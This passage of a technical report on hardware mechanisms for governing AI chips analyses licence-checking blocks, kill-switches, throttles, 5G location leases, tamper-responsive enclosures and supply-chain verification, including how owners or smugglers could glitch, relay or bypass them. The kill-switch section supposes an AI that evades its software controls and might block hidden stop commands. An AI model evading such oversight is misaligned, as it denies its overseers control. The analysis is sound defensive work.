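1,000 × 1,000,000 × 2 × 5 × 365 = 3.65 × 10¹² licences.

The paper gives 36 × 10¹², which would require 10,000 blocks per chip. A 128-bit nonce has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so the chance of a match is about 10⁻²⁶ with the corrected total and 10⁻²⁵ with the paper's, and the error makes no practical difference. If all billion blocks tried a new nonce every second for five years, the chance of even one match would be about two in a billion.

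A faulty random number generator would make nonces much more likely to repeat. If only 40 of the 128 bits were unpredictable, there would be about 1.1 × 10¹² possible nonces, and licences would already exist for roughly 96% of them. Petrie recommends combining several independent sources of randomness, so that the nonce stays unpredictable as long as one of them works.

With 10,000 blocks per chip, the authority also has to sign a billion licences each time the fleet renews, or about 11,600 a second if renewals are daily. A power cut is worse because it resets every allowance to zero, so all the chips need licences at once. At the same signing rate, the last chip would restart a day later, however long its previous licence was meant to last. The authority could instead sign one hash that covers all of a chip's nonces, but each block would then need extra circuits to confirm that its own nonce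 was included.

The nonces might worry a company that keeps its chips off the internet for security. Petrie estimates them at about 10 kilobytes per chip, which is roughly right for 1,000 blocks. With 10,000 blocks, they total 160 kilobytes per chip, or 16 gigabytes a day for the fleet. Random numbers look just like encrypted data, so the company couldn't easily tell if the chips were sending out encrypted data instead. At that rate, chips secretly designed to leak data could send out a one-terabyte model in about two months.

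### Blocks that work differently

Petrie sketches three other kinds of block that a chip could include alongside the main one, so that an attack that breaks one kind wouldn't also break the others.

A block does not need random numbers if it makes each nonce from its own serial number and a count of the licences it has used. Five years of daily licences would use 1,826 of the block's 2,000 antifuse bits. That leaves 174 for restarts, enough for a chip that restarts 20 times a year. A chip with ten thousand such blocks would need 20 million antifuses.

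Another kind of block replaces the public key with a 256-bit secret it shares with the authority. The block sends a random nonce, the authority encrypts it with the secret, and the block checks the result. This design guards against quantum computers but puts secrets on the chip. Petrie recommends giving every block a different secret, so that an attacker who extracts one block's secret can unlock only that block. If each of the fleet's chips had 10,000 such blocks, the authority would have to guard a billion secrets. They would fit in 32 gigabytes, and a thief who copied them could license all those blocks.

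The last kind uses no cryptography. While the chip is still in a trusted facility, the manufacturer writes 10,000 secret bits into the block's antifuses and gives the authority a copy. For each licence, a random nonce selects 50 positions, and a valid licence must contain the bits at those positions. About 100 licences over five years would reveal at most 5,000 bits, or half the secret. Petrie reasons that an attacker who kept every licence would know about 25 of the next 50 bits and need roughly 2²⁵ guesses to find the rest. If the block allows one guess a second, that takes about a year.

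An attacker could probably do it much faster. Suppose the block issues a new nonce after each wrong answer. The attacker has a 50% chance of knowing each requested bit and, if not, a 50% chance of guessing it, so on average three bits in four will be right. The chance of getting all 50 right is 0.75⁵⁰, or about one in 1.8 million, which at one try a second takes about 20 days on average. Petrie's estimate is higher because it uses an average nonce, whereas the attacker benefits from the occasional nonce that selects mostly known bits. The weakness is easy to fix. With 20,000 secret bits and 100 bits in each licence, the same attack would take about 100,000 years.

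### When thousands of locks fail together

In computer security, a defender usually has to succeed every time and an attacker only once. Petrie argues that the blocks reverse this, because the attacker has to defeat thousands of them without damaging the chip. The argument holds for attacks that open one block at a time. The main attacker Petrie considers is a secret project with $1 billion that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. It could spend up to $100,000 per chip, which is only $10 per block if each chip has 10,000 blocks.

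Ten dollars may still be enough if the attack is automated. A glitch is a brief disturbance, such as a dip in voltage or a laser pulse, that makes a circuit skip a step. Suppose a glitch opens a block one time in ten, each attempt takes a second and opened blocks stay open. Opening a chip's 10,000 blocks one after another would take about 28 hours, so 32 machines could unlock 10,000 chips in a year. The blocks must therefore also make each attempt slow, unreliable or expensive. Petrie proposes random timing, so that one disturbance can't hit many blocks at the right moment, and detectors that reset the allowance when they detect a glitch.

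An attacker may not need to open every block. If a chip has 100 cores (the units that do the calculations) with 100 blocks in each, someone who opens the blocks in 50 cores can use half the chip. Gates on routes that every core uses, such as the path to memory, would prevent this.

The reversal also fails if the blocks share a weakness. Suppose the signature checker mistakenly accepts a signature of all zeros. One forged licence would then open every block on every chip of that design. If the chance of such a flaw is 5%, it stays 5% whether a chip has one block or 10,000. Using four different block designs would reduce the chance of a full bypass to about six in a million if an attacker had to defeat all four and their flaws were unrelated. The second condition is doubtful, because engineers working from the same specification often make the same mistakes.

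Using several designs also makes it more likely that one of them will stop lawful work. If each has a 5% chance of a flaw that blocks a properly licensed chip, the chance that at least one of the four has such a flaw is 19%. Random breakdowns are less of a concern, even though any of 10,000 blocks could fail. If 1% of the fleet's chips break down each year and faults are spread evenly over their transistors, faults in the blocks would stop about five chips a year. That is within the sample guarantee of no more than ten mistaken stops a year, but it leaves little room for stops caused by lost licences.

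A shared key is as dangerous as a shared flaw, because if every block has the same public key, anyone who steals the matching private key can sign licences for all of them. Petrie suggests using separate keys for each batch and requiring several parties to sign each licence.

Attackers could also avoid the gates. If the designer gated the floating-point circuits but forgot the whole-number ones, an owner could run an AI model that uses only whole-number arithmetic, without opening any block. Petrie proposes auditing the layout to confirm that every route for calculation or data passes through several blocks. The audit should also cover the factory's test circuits, which can often set values deep inside a finished chip. If they still worked after the sale, an owner might be able to write an allowance into every block.

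The embedded off-switch is still only a proposal. Petrie reports no simulation or test chip, and Ansari lists on-chip metering, including these blocks, among the mechanisms without working prototypes. Ansari also compares the blocks with two alternatives. FlexHEG's single guarantee processor is easier to enclose and protect, but its failure would defeat the whole mechanism, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip. Adapting the performance counters in current chips would cost least but would be the weakest option against a determined owner, because firmware can access those counters.

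### A command that software cannot forge

Some engineers built or simulated parts of an off-switch in 2026. *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, a Princeton undergraduate thesis (Forzani, 2026), returns to the stop command, this time for use against an AI system that gets round the software meant to control it. A trusted monitor outside the GPU sends a 64-byte encrypted message, and a small circuit checks for that message in the data on its way to memory. The circuit verifies the message with a secret key stored on the chip and uses a counter to reject repeats. A valid message disables or slows the GPU. The circuit is invisible to both the operating system and the AI model.

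Forzani wrote the circuit in the code engineers use to specify chips and tested it with two GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU. The circuit recognised genuine messages, rejected repeated ones and switched correctly between states. Each check took about 1,376 clock cycles, or one microsecond at the A100's speed. The circuit would occupy less than a millionth of a GPU's area.

Forzani also tried to hide the command from the AI by encoding it in ordinary-looking sentences, which the GPU would need to run a language model to decode. This worked less well, because a statistical test can pick out the sentences and the decoding program behaves differently from normal AI work. An AI that recognised the sentences might be able to block them. Smugglers don't need to recognise them, because they can keep the monitor's messages from reaching the chip. The circuit might help a company control its own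 AI, but on its own it can't stop people using stolen chips.

### Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) looked for gates that slow AI work but leave the chip useful for other things. They simulated an A100 running language models, tested ten ways of restricting its memory system and clocks, and kept four. One of the four, which limits the fast memory inside each core, came from Malek's *The AI Kill Switch* (2026), another Princeton thesis, which also includes a circuit design for it.

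A language model first processes the whole prompt, then produces the answer one piece at a time. The table shows how much speed each of these two phases lost at the strongest setting, which cut the resource to an eighth or made the delay eight times longer. The L2 cache is a store of recently used data that all the cores share.

| What the throttle restricts | Speed lost, processing the prompt | Speed lost, producing the answer |
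|---|---|---|
| Size of the L2 cache | 80% | 3% |
| Delay in reaching the L2 cache | 3% | 80% |
| Rate of replies from the L2 cache | 66% | 19% |
| Access to memory inside each core | 63% | 17% |

No single throttle works well on both phases. Shrinking the cache makes the first phase five times slower but hardly affects the second, so a job that spends half its time on each takes about three times as long. Adding the delay raises that to about five times. The combination is also harder to avoid, because an owner who processed fewer requests at once to escape one throttle would be slowed more by the other.

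The throttles need few new parts, at most about 10,700 one-bit storage circuits each. They also act quickly. The slowest, which shrinks the cache, reached its full effect after about 80,000 cycles. At 1.41 billion cycles a second, that is 57 microseconds, though the paper gives it as 50 milliseconds.

In the simulations, six programs unrelated to language models, including graphics and scientific ones, generally slowed far less, with the main exception being a physics program that relies heavily on the memory inside each core. Because throttled chips keep working, a mistaken trigger does less harm than a complete stop would. Throttling is also a weak punishment for theft for the same reason, since 500 smuggled chips at a fifth of their normal speed still do the work of 100. Ma and colleagues tested only how finished models run, so a regulator concerned about forbidden training would need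 new tests. They also assume that nobody can alter the chip, and they do not specify what should trigger the throttle, which could be a missing licence as easily as a command.

### Short leases tied to a place

With an ordinary licence, somebody has to decide whether the chip should keep it. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) proposes automating that decision by checking the chip's location. The design packages a 5G radio with the GPU and installs a private 5G cell at each approved site, run by a licensed phone company rather than the chips' owner. A verifier sends the chip a challenge through the cell, times the reply, and compares the cell named in the reply with the phone company's records. If both checks pass, the verifier returns a signed lease, which is a short-lived licence. The chip computes only while it has a current lease, so cutting the radio link stops it once the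 lease expires.

The timing has to be strict because smugglers could move the chip and relay its messages to the approved cell through optical fibre, which adds only a millisecond per 100 km. The verifier has to accept the slowest normal replies, so smugglers can hide a relay's delay in the gap between the fastest and slowest ones. In simulations of ordinary 5G, that gap was 39.28 milliseconds, and the verifier rejected every relayed reply only at distances of 2,000 km or more. With 5G settings meant for fast, reliable messages, the gap fell to 2.60 milliseconds, and the verifier rejected every reply relayed over 300 km.

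The verifier sets its time limit so that one honest reply in 1,000 fails. An earlier design called PowerCATS, which sends its timing signals along power lines, permanently erases a chip's key after a failed check. When Rajaraman and colleagues applied that rule to their simulated replies, it disabled 11 of 20 honest chips within 1,000 checks. This is close to the expected share, since an honest chip has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 checks. With leases, a chip that fails a check can resume when it next passes one, and none of the 20 honest chips stopped for longer than one round.

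Even that could be too disruptive for a large fleet. If each lease lasts only until the next check, about 100 of the 100,000 chips will be stopped at any time, and one stopped chip can hold up a training run that uses thousands. If each lease covers three checks, a chip stops only after three failures in a row, which happens about once in a billion checks if the failures are unrelated. But with hourly checks, a stolen chip would then run for up to three hours instead of one. Rajaraman and colleagues leave the lease length to whoever runs the system.

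Leases alone wouldn't stop a short relay that fails only some of its checks, so the verifier also flags any chip that fails nine or more of its last 1,000 checks. In the simulated data, this rule flagged no honest chips, 14 of 20 chips relayed across 50 km, and all 20 relayed across 100 km. Flagging a chip at 100 km typically took 374 checks, or nearly 16 days with hourly checks.

These results come from simulations of one chip on an otherwise unused cell. Rajaraman and colleagues tested the lease rules on recorded reply times and did not simulate the comparison with the phone company's records. The location guarantee depends on their assumption that the package resists tampering, since a stolen key would let a device at the approved site collect leases for a chip abroad.

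## Protecting the root against physical attack

Other reporting mechanisms and off-switches need physical protection, as the 5G leases do. Designers can put the hardware inside a tamper-evident, tamper-resistant or tamper-responsive enclosure, but first they have to decide how much of it to enclose.

### Choosing the boundary

A GPU's package holds one or more dies (single pieces of silicon) and several stacks of fast memory. The package sits on a circuit board, a server tray holds several boards, and a rack holds many trays. Petrie and Aarne point out that the protected boundary could go around a chip, a rack or even a whole data centre.

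| Boundary | What it encloses | What stays exposed | Repairs it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit block | Keys and licence checks | The cores that do the work, the memory and all links | None |
| Die | Every circuit on the silicon | Memory and all links | None, since nobody repairs a die |
| Package | Dies and fast memory | Links to other chips, power supply | Work on the memory stacks |
| Board | Package, power circuits, firmware memory | Links to other boards | Replacing a failed power part |
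| Tray | Several GPUs, often with a main processor and network card | Cables between trays | Replacing one GPU or network card |
| Rack | Dozens of GPUs and the cables between them | Cables leaving the rack | Nearly all routine repairs |

Data that crosses the boundary needs encryption, because the owner can tap any wire outside it. Petrie and Aarne estimate what this would cost an H100. The chip exchanges 3 × 10¹² bytes a second with its memory, encryption takes about 75 operations per byte, and the chip can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second:

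3 × 10¹² × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵) = 11%.

A boundary around the die leaves the memory outside, so data moving between them must be encrypted, which would use about 11% of the chip's computing power. With a boundary around the package, only the links to other chips need encryption. Encrypting the fastest of those links would use about 3%. Dedicated encryption circuits might reduce both figures.

Small boundaries are hard to attack. An attacker would probably need a focused ion beam, a laboratory machine that edits chips at microscopic scale, to alter circuits on a die. They are slow to introduce, however, because they need the manufacturer's help. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding new hardware to all leading AI chips would take one to four years. Older chips would then remain useful for the most advanced AI work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Other companies could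 sooner fit enclosures to trays or racks of existing chips.

A sealed rack is difficult to maintain. Nvidia's NVL72 rack holds 72 GPUs. If 1% of GPUs fail each year, 97% of sealed racks will contain at least one failed GPU within five years. The buyer could treat some GPUs as spares. If a rack is still useful with 64 working GPUs, about 99% of racks would last five years unopened, not counting failures of fans, pumps and power supplies. Petrie and Aarne think spares suit the NVL72, whose GPUs connect through central switches, better than Google's grids of AI chips, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between others.

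An enclosure around a whole rack is a better target than one around a single chip, because opening it gives the attacker access to more chips. If opening either enclosure undetected costs $100,000, a rack of 72 chips brings the attacker's cost per chip down to about $1,400.

Protecting each part separately may not be enough either. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for use in data centres, which means taking the product apart without breaking into the chips. One remedy is pairing, in which components compare identifiers and will not work in a new combination. Designers can also put one boundary inside another. An outer enclosure keeps laboratory tools away from the die, and if it failed, Petrie's scattered security blocks could still protect the die.

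### Seals and cameras

Inspectors who can visit a site can close the enclosure with a seal that has a random pattern, photograph the pattern, and check it against the photograph on later visits. Nuclear inspectors already use seals and continuous video, and Petrie and Aarne think both would be fairly simple to adapt, since most data centres have cameras. They warn that some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated, but doubt that a company could defeat the seals on a large share of its chips unnoticed.

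An imperfect seal can still protect a large fleet. Suppose the company opens 1,000 of its 100,000 enclosures, and inspectors recognise a replaced seal only half the time. Checking 300 random enclosures would give them a 78% chance of finding at least one replaced seal, compared with 95% if they could always recognise one. Checking 600 would raise the chance to 95%.

Cameras need their own root of trust, because otherwise the company could send old pictures. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses cameras built to resist tampering, but Avellar and Grunewald report that nobody sells them commercially. They suggest substituting an ordinary security camera made by Axis, which contains a TPM and digital certificates. They found no confirmation that it also records the time and place in its pictures, which a regulator would need to reject old footage.

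### Meshes and other sensors

No inspector will see the seals on smuggled chips, so the enclosure has to detect an attack. Many secure devices use a conductive mesh, a fine metal track that winds back and forth across the inside of the walls. A circuit continuously measures the track's resistance or capacitance (its ability to hold electric charge). A drill that cuts or disturbs the track changes the reading.

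Other sensors detect attacks that leave the walls intact. A voltage sensor can detect a glitch, and a light sensor can detect an opened lid or a laser. Temperature sensors matter because a very cold memory chip can keep its contents for a while after the power goes off, giving a thief time to read them. Petrie and Aarne suggest spreading the sensors out and letting each one trigger the response independently, so an attacker can't defeat them all at a single point.

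According to O'Gara and colleagues, much of the research on tampering concerns smart cards and other low-power devices. An AI chip draws hundreds of watts or more, and its power demand can jump when a calculation starts. The voltage sensor must distinguish that jump from a glitch.

### Listening to the inside of a case

Paul Staat and colleagues proposed in *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) that radio can monitor a whole case without a mesh on every wall. One antenna inside the case transmits and another receives. The signal bounces off everything in between, so even a small new object changes the received signal. The device stores a reference reading in a trusted place, compares later readings with it, and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold.

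Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, tested the idea on a working desktop computer. A robot pushed a needle 0.3 millimetres thick through the lid at 250 positions, to a depth of two centimetres. The system detected the needle every time when its signals were spread over 7 gigahertz of radio frequencies. A band that wide may break radio regulations, so they also tried a band of only 20 megahertz, and the system missed 77.2% of the insertions.

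Adding a circuit board with 64 small reflectors, each with two settings, improved the narrow band. Changing the settings changes the signal's path. In a trial of 50 random combinations at one frequency, the share of missed needles ranged from 36% to 70%. The reflectors also make the system harder to fool. An attacker who had built an exact copy of the computer might otherwise work out the expected signal and transmit a fake one. The attacker would now also need to know which of about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible combinations was in use.

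Detecting needles is a demanding test of sensitivity, but a desktop computer is a much easier setting for it than an AI server. The measuring instrument was also outside the case, where an attacker could reach it, so a product would need a version small enough to fit inside.

### Enclosures that produce a key

Meshes and radio sensors stop working when they lose power, but an enclosure that works as a physical unclonable function (PUF) can protect a chip without a battery. Its walls contain a mesh with small random differences in its electrical properties. At start-up, a circuit measures these differences and turns them into a key, which decrypts the chip's stored secrets. If someone drills through the wall while the power is off, the mesh's electrical properties change and the circuit can no longer produce the key at the next start-up.

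Like a PUF made from memory cells, the enclosure needs error correction, because heat and age also change its measurements. Suppose it takes 1,000 readings and can correct up to 50 errors. If ageing has altered ten readings, a hole that alters another 20 won't prevent the chip from recovering its key. The designer has to make the mesh fine enough that any hole an attacker could use alters far more readings than years of normal use.

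Petrie and Aarne note that producing the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks on a running chip. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that the circuit derive the key once, then monitor continuously and erase the key if it detects an attack. While the chip runs, the key also exists in ordinary circuits that an attacker might probe, so the enclosure must surround those circuits closely enough that nobody can reach them without destroying the mesh.

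### Matching the response to the guarantee

If inspectors can visit and the guarantee concerns reports, a tamper-evident enclosure may be enough. It doesn't need a battery or any means of destroying the chip.

To protect secrets such as device keys, a customer's data or an AI model's weights, the device must erase them before an attacker can read them. The verifier should also learn of the attack, so that nobody keeps trusting the chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each chip send frequent "all OK" messages and that someone investigate any chip that stops sending them.

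To guarantee how a chip will be used in the future, the tamper response has to disable the chip permanently before an attacker can disable the off-switch. Erasing the device key isn't enough, because a smuggler with 500 stolen chips doesn't need their attestations, only their ability to compute.

The designer could encrypt something the chip needs, such as its firmware, and have the key erased when a sensor detects tampering. Petrie and Aarne warn that if every chip uses the same firmware, an attacker needs only one unencrypted copy, which a single dishonest employee of the manufacturer could supply. Settings that differ from chip to chip would be harder to replace, provided the attacker couldn't work them out by testing the chip.

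Other methods damage the hardware itself:

| Method | Can it go on existing designs? | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Erase a key or settings the chip needs | Sometimes | Security modules already erase keys, but an attacker may find a copy of what the key protected |
| Change antifuses throughout the die | No | The parts are familiar, but the manufacturer has to design the chip around them |
| Damage circuits with excess voltage | Yes | Needs fairly simple additional circuits |
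| Damage the die with heat or chemicals | Possibly | Experimental |

A tamper response that uses heat, antifuses or excess voltage needs its energy stored inside the enclosure, because otherwise the owner could prevent it by unplugging the chip. A data-centre operator would also want proof that a heat-based method could not start a fire. Antifuses avoid that danger and leave little for an attacker to intercept, so they look like the best choice for a new chip, but excess voltage is more realistic for existing designs.

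### False alarms in a large fleet

A permanent response makes every false alarm expensive. Suppose each chip has one false alarm every 1,000 years on average. The fleet then has

100,000 chips ÷ 1,000 chip-years per alarm = 100 alarms a year.

Each false alarm destroys a $25,000 chip, so 100 false alarms a year cost the company $2.5 million. It could probably afford this, since it would already lose 1,000 chips a year if 1% failed for ordinary reasons. A training run that used the whole fleet would lose a chip to a false alarm every three or four days and to an ordinary failure every nine hours.

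But 100 mistaken stops a year is ten times what the sample guarantee allows. To meet it, each chip must average no more than one false alarm per 10,000 years. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 chip-years without a false alarm. A trial of 10,000 chips would take three years, by which time the chips might be obsolete.

The radio experiment was far from this standard. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues set the threshold at the largest difference they saw without a needle, so none of those readings could count as a false alarm. With 250 such readings, the next one has about a one in 250 chance of exceeding the threshold. If the device took an independent reading every second, it would raise a false alarm about every four minutes. One false alarm per 1,000 years allows only one error in about 32 billion readings. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the device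 miss more needles.

Requiring two sensors to agree before triggering the tamper response makes false alarms much rarer. Suppose each sensor gives one false reading a day, lasting a second. If the errors are unrelated, both will occur in the same second only about once every 237 years. But an attacker then has to fool only one of the two sensors to avoid the response. Some errors will also be related. If a cooling failure overheats a hall with 5,000 chips and trips every temperature sensor, the owner could lose $125 million of hardware in a few minutes.

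A milder first response would limit such losses. The chip could pause and erase its temporary keys after one suspicious reading, then destroy itself if the evidence grew stronger. A chip used for reporting could need only the first response, and an inspector would examine it before the manufacturer issued a new key. An off-switch can't depend on an inspection, so it needs the destructive response and a very low false-alarm rate.

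False alarms also make it easier for an attacker to hide failed attempts. If the company ruined 20 chips a year practising an attack in a private laboratory, the regulator would see 120 disabled chips instead of 100. The company should therefore have to hand over every disabled chip for examination.

### Heat, repairs and shipping

Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, and all of that heat has to leave the enclosure. One option is to run the protective layer between the chip and its cooler. The temperature difference across such a layer is

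ΔT = P × t ÷ (k × A),

where P is the power, t the layer's thickness, k its ability to conduct heat and A its area. Suppose the layer is plastic film a tenth of a millimetre thick, with k = 0.3 watts per metre per degree, and covers 16 square centimetres. The difference is 250°C, which would destroy the chip. A film one-tenth as thick would add 25°C. Copper would add almost nothing, but a mesh needs insulation between its tracks, so it can't be solid copper.

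The other option is to enclose the cooler as well, but then air or liquid normally has to pass through the wall. Petrie and Aarne suggest letting air in through metal foam, which blocks any straight path for a tool, and using radio to detect changes in the foam. But moving fans disturb the signal. With liquid cooling, a sealed loop inside the enclosure could pass its heat to a second loop outside, so no coolant has to cross the wall.

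Repairs need rules as well as engineering, because a technician who is allowed to open an enclosure to replace a fan could also tamper with a chip. A radio system has the advantage that someone can take a new reference reading after the repair. That person must be independent of the company, since a reading taken after tampering would make the altered enclosure look normal. Petrie and Aarne want designers to plan repair procedures and test them together with the enclosure.

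Chips also need protection while they are in crates, often without outside power. O'Gara and colleagues compare this to refrigerated shipping and suggest a battery inside the enclosure. A larger battery outside could supply most of the power, and the inner one would take over while the outer one is replaced. The designer must also decide what happens when both run out. Suppose customs officers hold 2,000 chips for longer than the batteries last. If the enclosures respond as they would to an attack, they destroy $50 million of chips. If they do nothing, an attacker can wait for the batteries to die. A PUF enclosure avoids this choice, which is probably the best reason to use one for an exported fleet.

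Petrie and Aarne guess that buyers would normally accept 1 to 2% extra cost for the whole mechanism, and about 5% if regulations required it. For a $25,000 chip, that is $250 to $500 normally, or about $1,250 under regulation. That budget has to cover all the sensors, batteries and cooling changes.

### What a FIPS 140-3 certificate shows

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for devices that store keys and perform cryptography. Accredited laboratories test products at one of four levels. A Level 1 product can use ordinary commercial parts or be purely software. At Level 2, tampering must leave evidence. A Level 3 device must also erase its secrets if someone opens a cover. At Level 4, the enclosure must detect penetration from any direction, and the device must protect itself against abnormal voltages and temperatures.

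In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted only four Level 4 products, sold by IBM and Private Machines. That count is now out of date because every certificate under the older standard, FIPS 140-2, moved to historical status on 21 September 2026, according to SecureW2's *FIPS 140-3 Explained*. US agencies can now buy only products validated under FIPS 140-3. The change affected at least two of IBM's Level 4 devices, the 4769 and the 4770, whose certificates appear in sec-certs' *IBM 4769-001 Cryptographic Coprocessor Security Module* and NIST's *Certificate #4558*. An older model, the 4767, was already historical, according to NIST's *Certificate #3164*.

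The devices did not become weaker that day, but a buyer who wants Level 4 has to check which models hold a new certificate rather than rely on the figure of four. Many current products are certified at lower levels. The newest entries in *Cryptographic Testing*, a list of 548 certificates from the test laboratory atsec, date from July and August 2026 and are at Level 1. The security module maker Utimaco announced a new Level 3 certificate in *u.trust GP HSM Se-Series Achieves FIPS 140-3 Level 3 Certification*.

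Even Level 4 certification doesn't show that a device can resist a state. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) points out that the standard was not explicitly written with state attackers in mind. A certificate shows that a device passed a laboratory's tests, but not how much it would cost to develop an attack or to repeat it on each chip. The regulator needs to know both costs. Petrie and Aarne found no public break of the Level 4 devices then on sale, though researchers had broken an older IBM model. They still think states can probably defeat the best enclosures, at an unknown cost per device.

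The certified products are also much simpler than an AI chip. Makers of small security cards don't have to remove 1,200 watts of heat or protect terabytes of data per second. A regulator could reasonably require Level 4 tests for a flexHEG's guarantee processor, but would need additional tests for the enclosure around the whole GPU.

### Current requirements and development times

AI companies want similar protection because foreign states may try to steal their models' weights, and a thief with physical access could try to read them from a running chip. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft published in March, addresses this threat. SL5, or Security Level 5, is meant to stop attacks comparable to the work of 1,000 experts over several years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

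The draft requires AI chips to have a built-in root of trust, encrypted links between chips, and memory that the server cannot read. Tamper protection must cover every place where confidential data is unencrypted, including the computing cores, so protecting a small security block isn't enough. The draft lets each organisation choose its sensors and lists erasing data as a possible response. It sets a FIPS level, Level 3, only for the devices that encrypt traffic between buildings.

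Current chips don't meet these requirements. Thiergart and colleagues note that Blackwell depends on the main processor's TEE to isolate its memory and check its code, and that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. They say it is an open question whether suitable chips will be ready in time for their target of 2028 or 2029.

SL5 is also designed for chips whose owner is the defender. Much of its physical protection comes from the building, with guards, double doors and a rule that nobody enters the most sensitive rooms alone. In the regulated fleet, the guards work for the suspected attacker. The draft also bans wireless devices and cameras from the sensitive rooms, so a regulator would probably need an exemption to use a radio-monitored enclosure or an inspector's video system. A regulator could use the SL5 requirements for the chip but would have to replace most of those for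 the building.

Gekker and colleagues interviewed more than 20 leaders in industry, government and research, who ranked a tamper-proof module for model weights eighth among the most important projects in AI security. The module would hold the weights and run the model inside one sealed device, ideally slowing it by less than 10%. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates of 18 months to four years for developing tamper resistance against attacks by states, and think the complete module is probably several years from production. CNAS gave the same range in January 2024, so either the work is no closer to completion or nobody has updated the estimate.

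A tamper-evident enclosure should be quicker to develop, because designers could reuse existing seals, locks and cameras. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take two to ten person-years of work and could be ready to deploy in one to three years. They want outside experts to try to defeat it before anyone relies on it. A regulator could reasonably plan on evidence of tampering and regular inspections for chips ordered in 2027. An off-switch that can withstand attack in a smuggler's laboratory would have to wait for a later generation of chips.

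## Checking a root of trust before relying on it

A sealed enclosure protects whatever the factory put inside it, including any mistakes and backdoors. The chip can't check its own root of trust, so people have to check it from outside by reading the design, watching the factory and cutting up a few finished chips. An attacker could plant a hardware Trojan, a malicious change to the circuits, in the source design, in the files on their way to the factory, on the production line or in a warehouse before delivery, and each of these stages needs a different check.

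### Reviewing the design

Engineers write a chip's design as source code, which reviewers can read. Reviewers list what the root must protect, such as the device key and the authority's public key, then trace every route by which another part of the chip could read or change it. They also look for development features left in the design, such as a debugging mode that still works after the chip is sold.

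The connections between parts need as much attention as the parts themselves. Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, used AI to examine the block of an open-source Nvidia accelerator that receives the commands for setting up the rest of the accelerator. In simulation, the block forwarded 30 of 31 test requests to other parts without checking whether the sender had permission; the remaining request used an address that belonged to no part. This may be harmless, because circuits elsewhere could keep unauthorised senders away from the block. But a reviewer who approved the block without examining those circuits would be relying on protection that may not exist.

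Some weaknesses are designed to look innocent. In *Part III* of the flexHEG reports, Aarne and Petrie (2025) mention two US encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, in which people have suspected the National Security Agency of planting subtle flaws. They suggest that rival states design the most sensitive parts together and justify every choice to each other, so that a choice without a good reason stands out. Even then, suspicious experts could review the design and miss a flaw.

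### Proving that the key stays locked

For a few crucial properties, engineers can use mathematical proof, known as formal verification. Take the circuit that locks away the device key K after start-up. A single bit, L, is 0 at reset and 1 when the key is locked. The boot code locks the key by setting a signal, S, to 1. At each tick of the chip's clock,

L(new) = L OR S

and the circuit's output is

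K AND (NOT L).

If L is 1, L OR S is 1 whatever S is, so the key stays locked until the next reset. While L is 1, NOT L is 0, so the output is 0 for every possible key. This argument holds for every program the company might run later, and no amount of testing could cover them all.

Real proofs involve thousands of such bits, and engineers use software to work out most of the steps. They can also prove properties of the boot code, for example that it never starts firmware that has failed its signature check. According to Petrie and Aarne, Nvidia appears to have formally verified the security logic on some of its GPUs' small control processors.

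A proof covers only the property the engineers wrote down. If the factory's test circuits can read the key K through a different wire, the proof is still correct, but the key leaks. The proof also assumes that the circuits always follow the rules of logic, so it doesn't cover a voltage glitch that flips L back to 0. A buyer who hears that a chip is "formally verified" should ask to see the list of properties and assumptions.

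### From the design to the masks

Design software turns the source code into a network of logic gates and then into a layout, which shows where every transistor and wire will go. Other programs check that the gates do what the source code specifies and that the layout matches the gates. Reviewers should run these checks themselves, preferably with tools from a different supplier, because a doctored tool could insert a backdoor or overlook one.

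The factory makes its masks from the layout file. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) point out that one person with access to the file could swap a few components without help from anyone else in the factory. They recommend signed files, strict access controls and a record of every change.

A signature lets the factory confirm that it received the approved layout, but not that the masks match the layout, because factories distort the shapes on a mask to compensate for the way light blurs them. So inspectors need software that predicts what each mask will print and compares the result with the layout.

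This check is valuable because one set of masks produces many chips, but the factory could keep a second set for a few special batches. Aarne and Petrie therefore propose locking the production machines to the approved design, so that making anything else requires permission from an international body. They would also put cameras and an observer from each major bloc in the factory.

### Witnessing the keys

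Next, the factory gives each chip its identity. If the chip generates its own device key, only the matching public key has to leave the chip, and the factory signs a certificate for it. Witnesses can't watch the key being generated inside the chip, so they should account for every certificate, including those for chips that failed testing. If the factory finishes 100,000 chips and signs 100,500 certificates, the extra 500 may be for device keys that somebody holds outside any chip and could use to forge reports on an ordinary computer. The witnesses should also pick finished chips at random and try to read the device key, overwrite it or turn debugging back on.

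Another useful check is to search the public keys for duplicates, which would suggest a faulty or sabotaged random number generator. If each device key had only 32 unpredictable bits instead of 256, there would be about 4.3 billion possible keys, and the fleet would have a 69% chance of containing at least one duplicate. With 40 unpredictable bits, the chance falls to 0.5%, so the search would almost certainly miss the weakness, even though an attacker testing a million keys a second could try every possible key in 13 days.

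### How many chips to inspect

To find out what the factory really made, inspectors can remove a chip's package, strip away its layers and photograph the circuits with an electron microscope. This destroys the chip, so they can do it only to a sample. If a share f of the chips is altered and inspectors choose n at random, the chance that they miss every altered chip is (1 − f)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, they need

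n ≥ log 0.05 ÷ log(1 − f).

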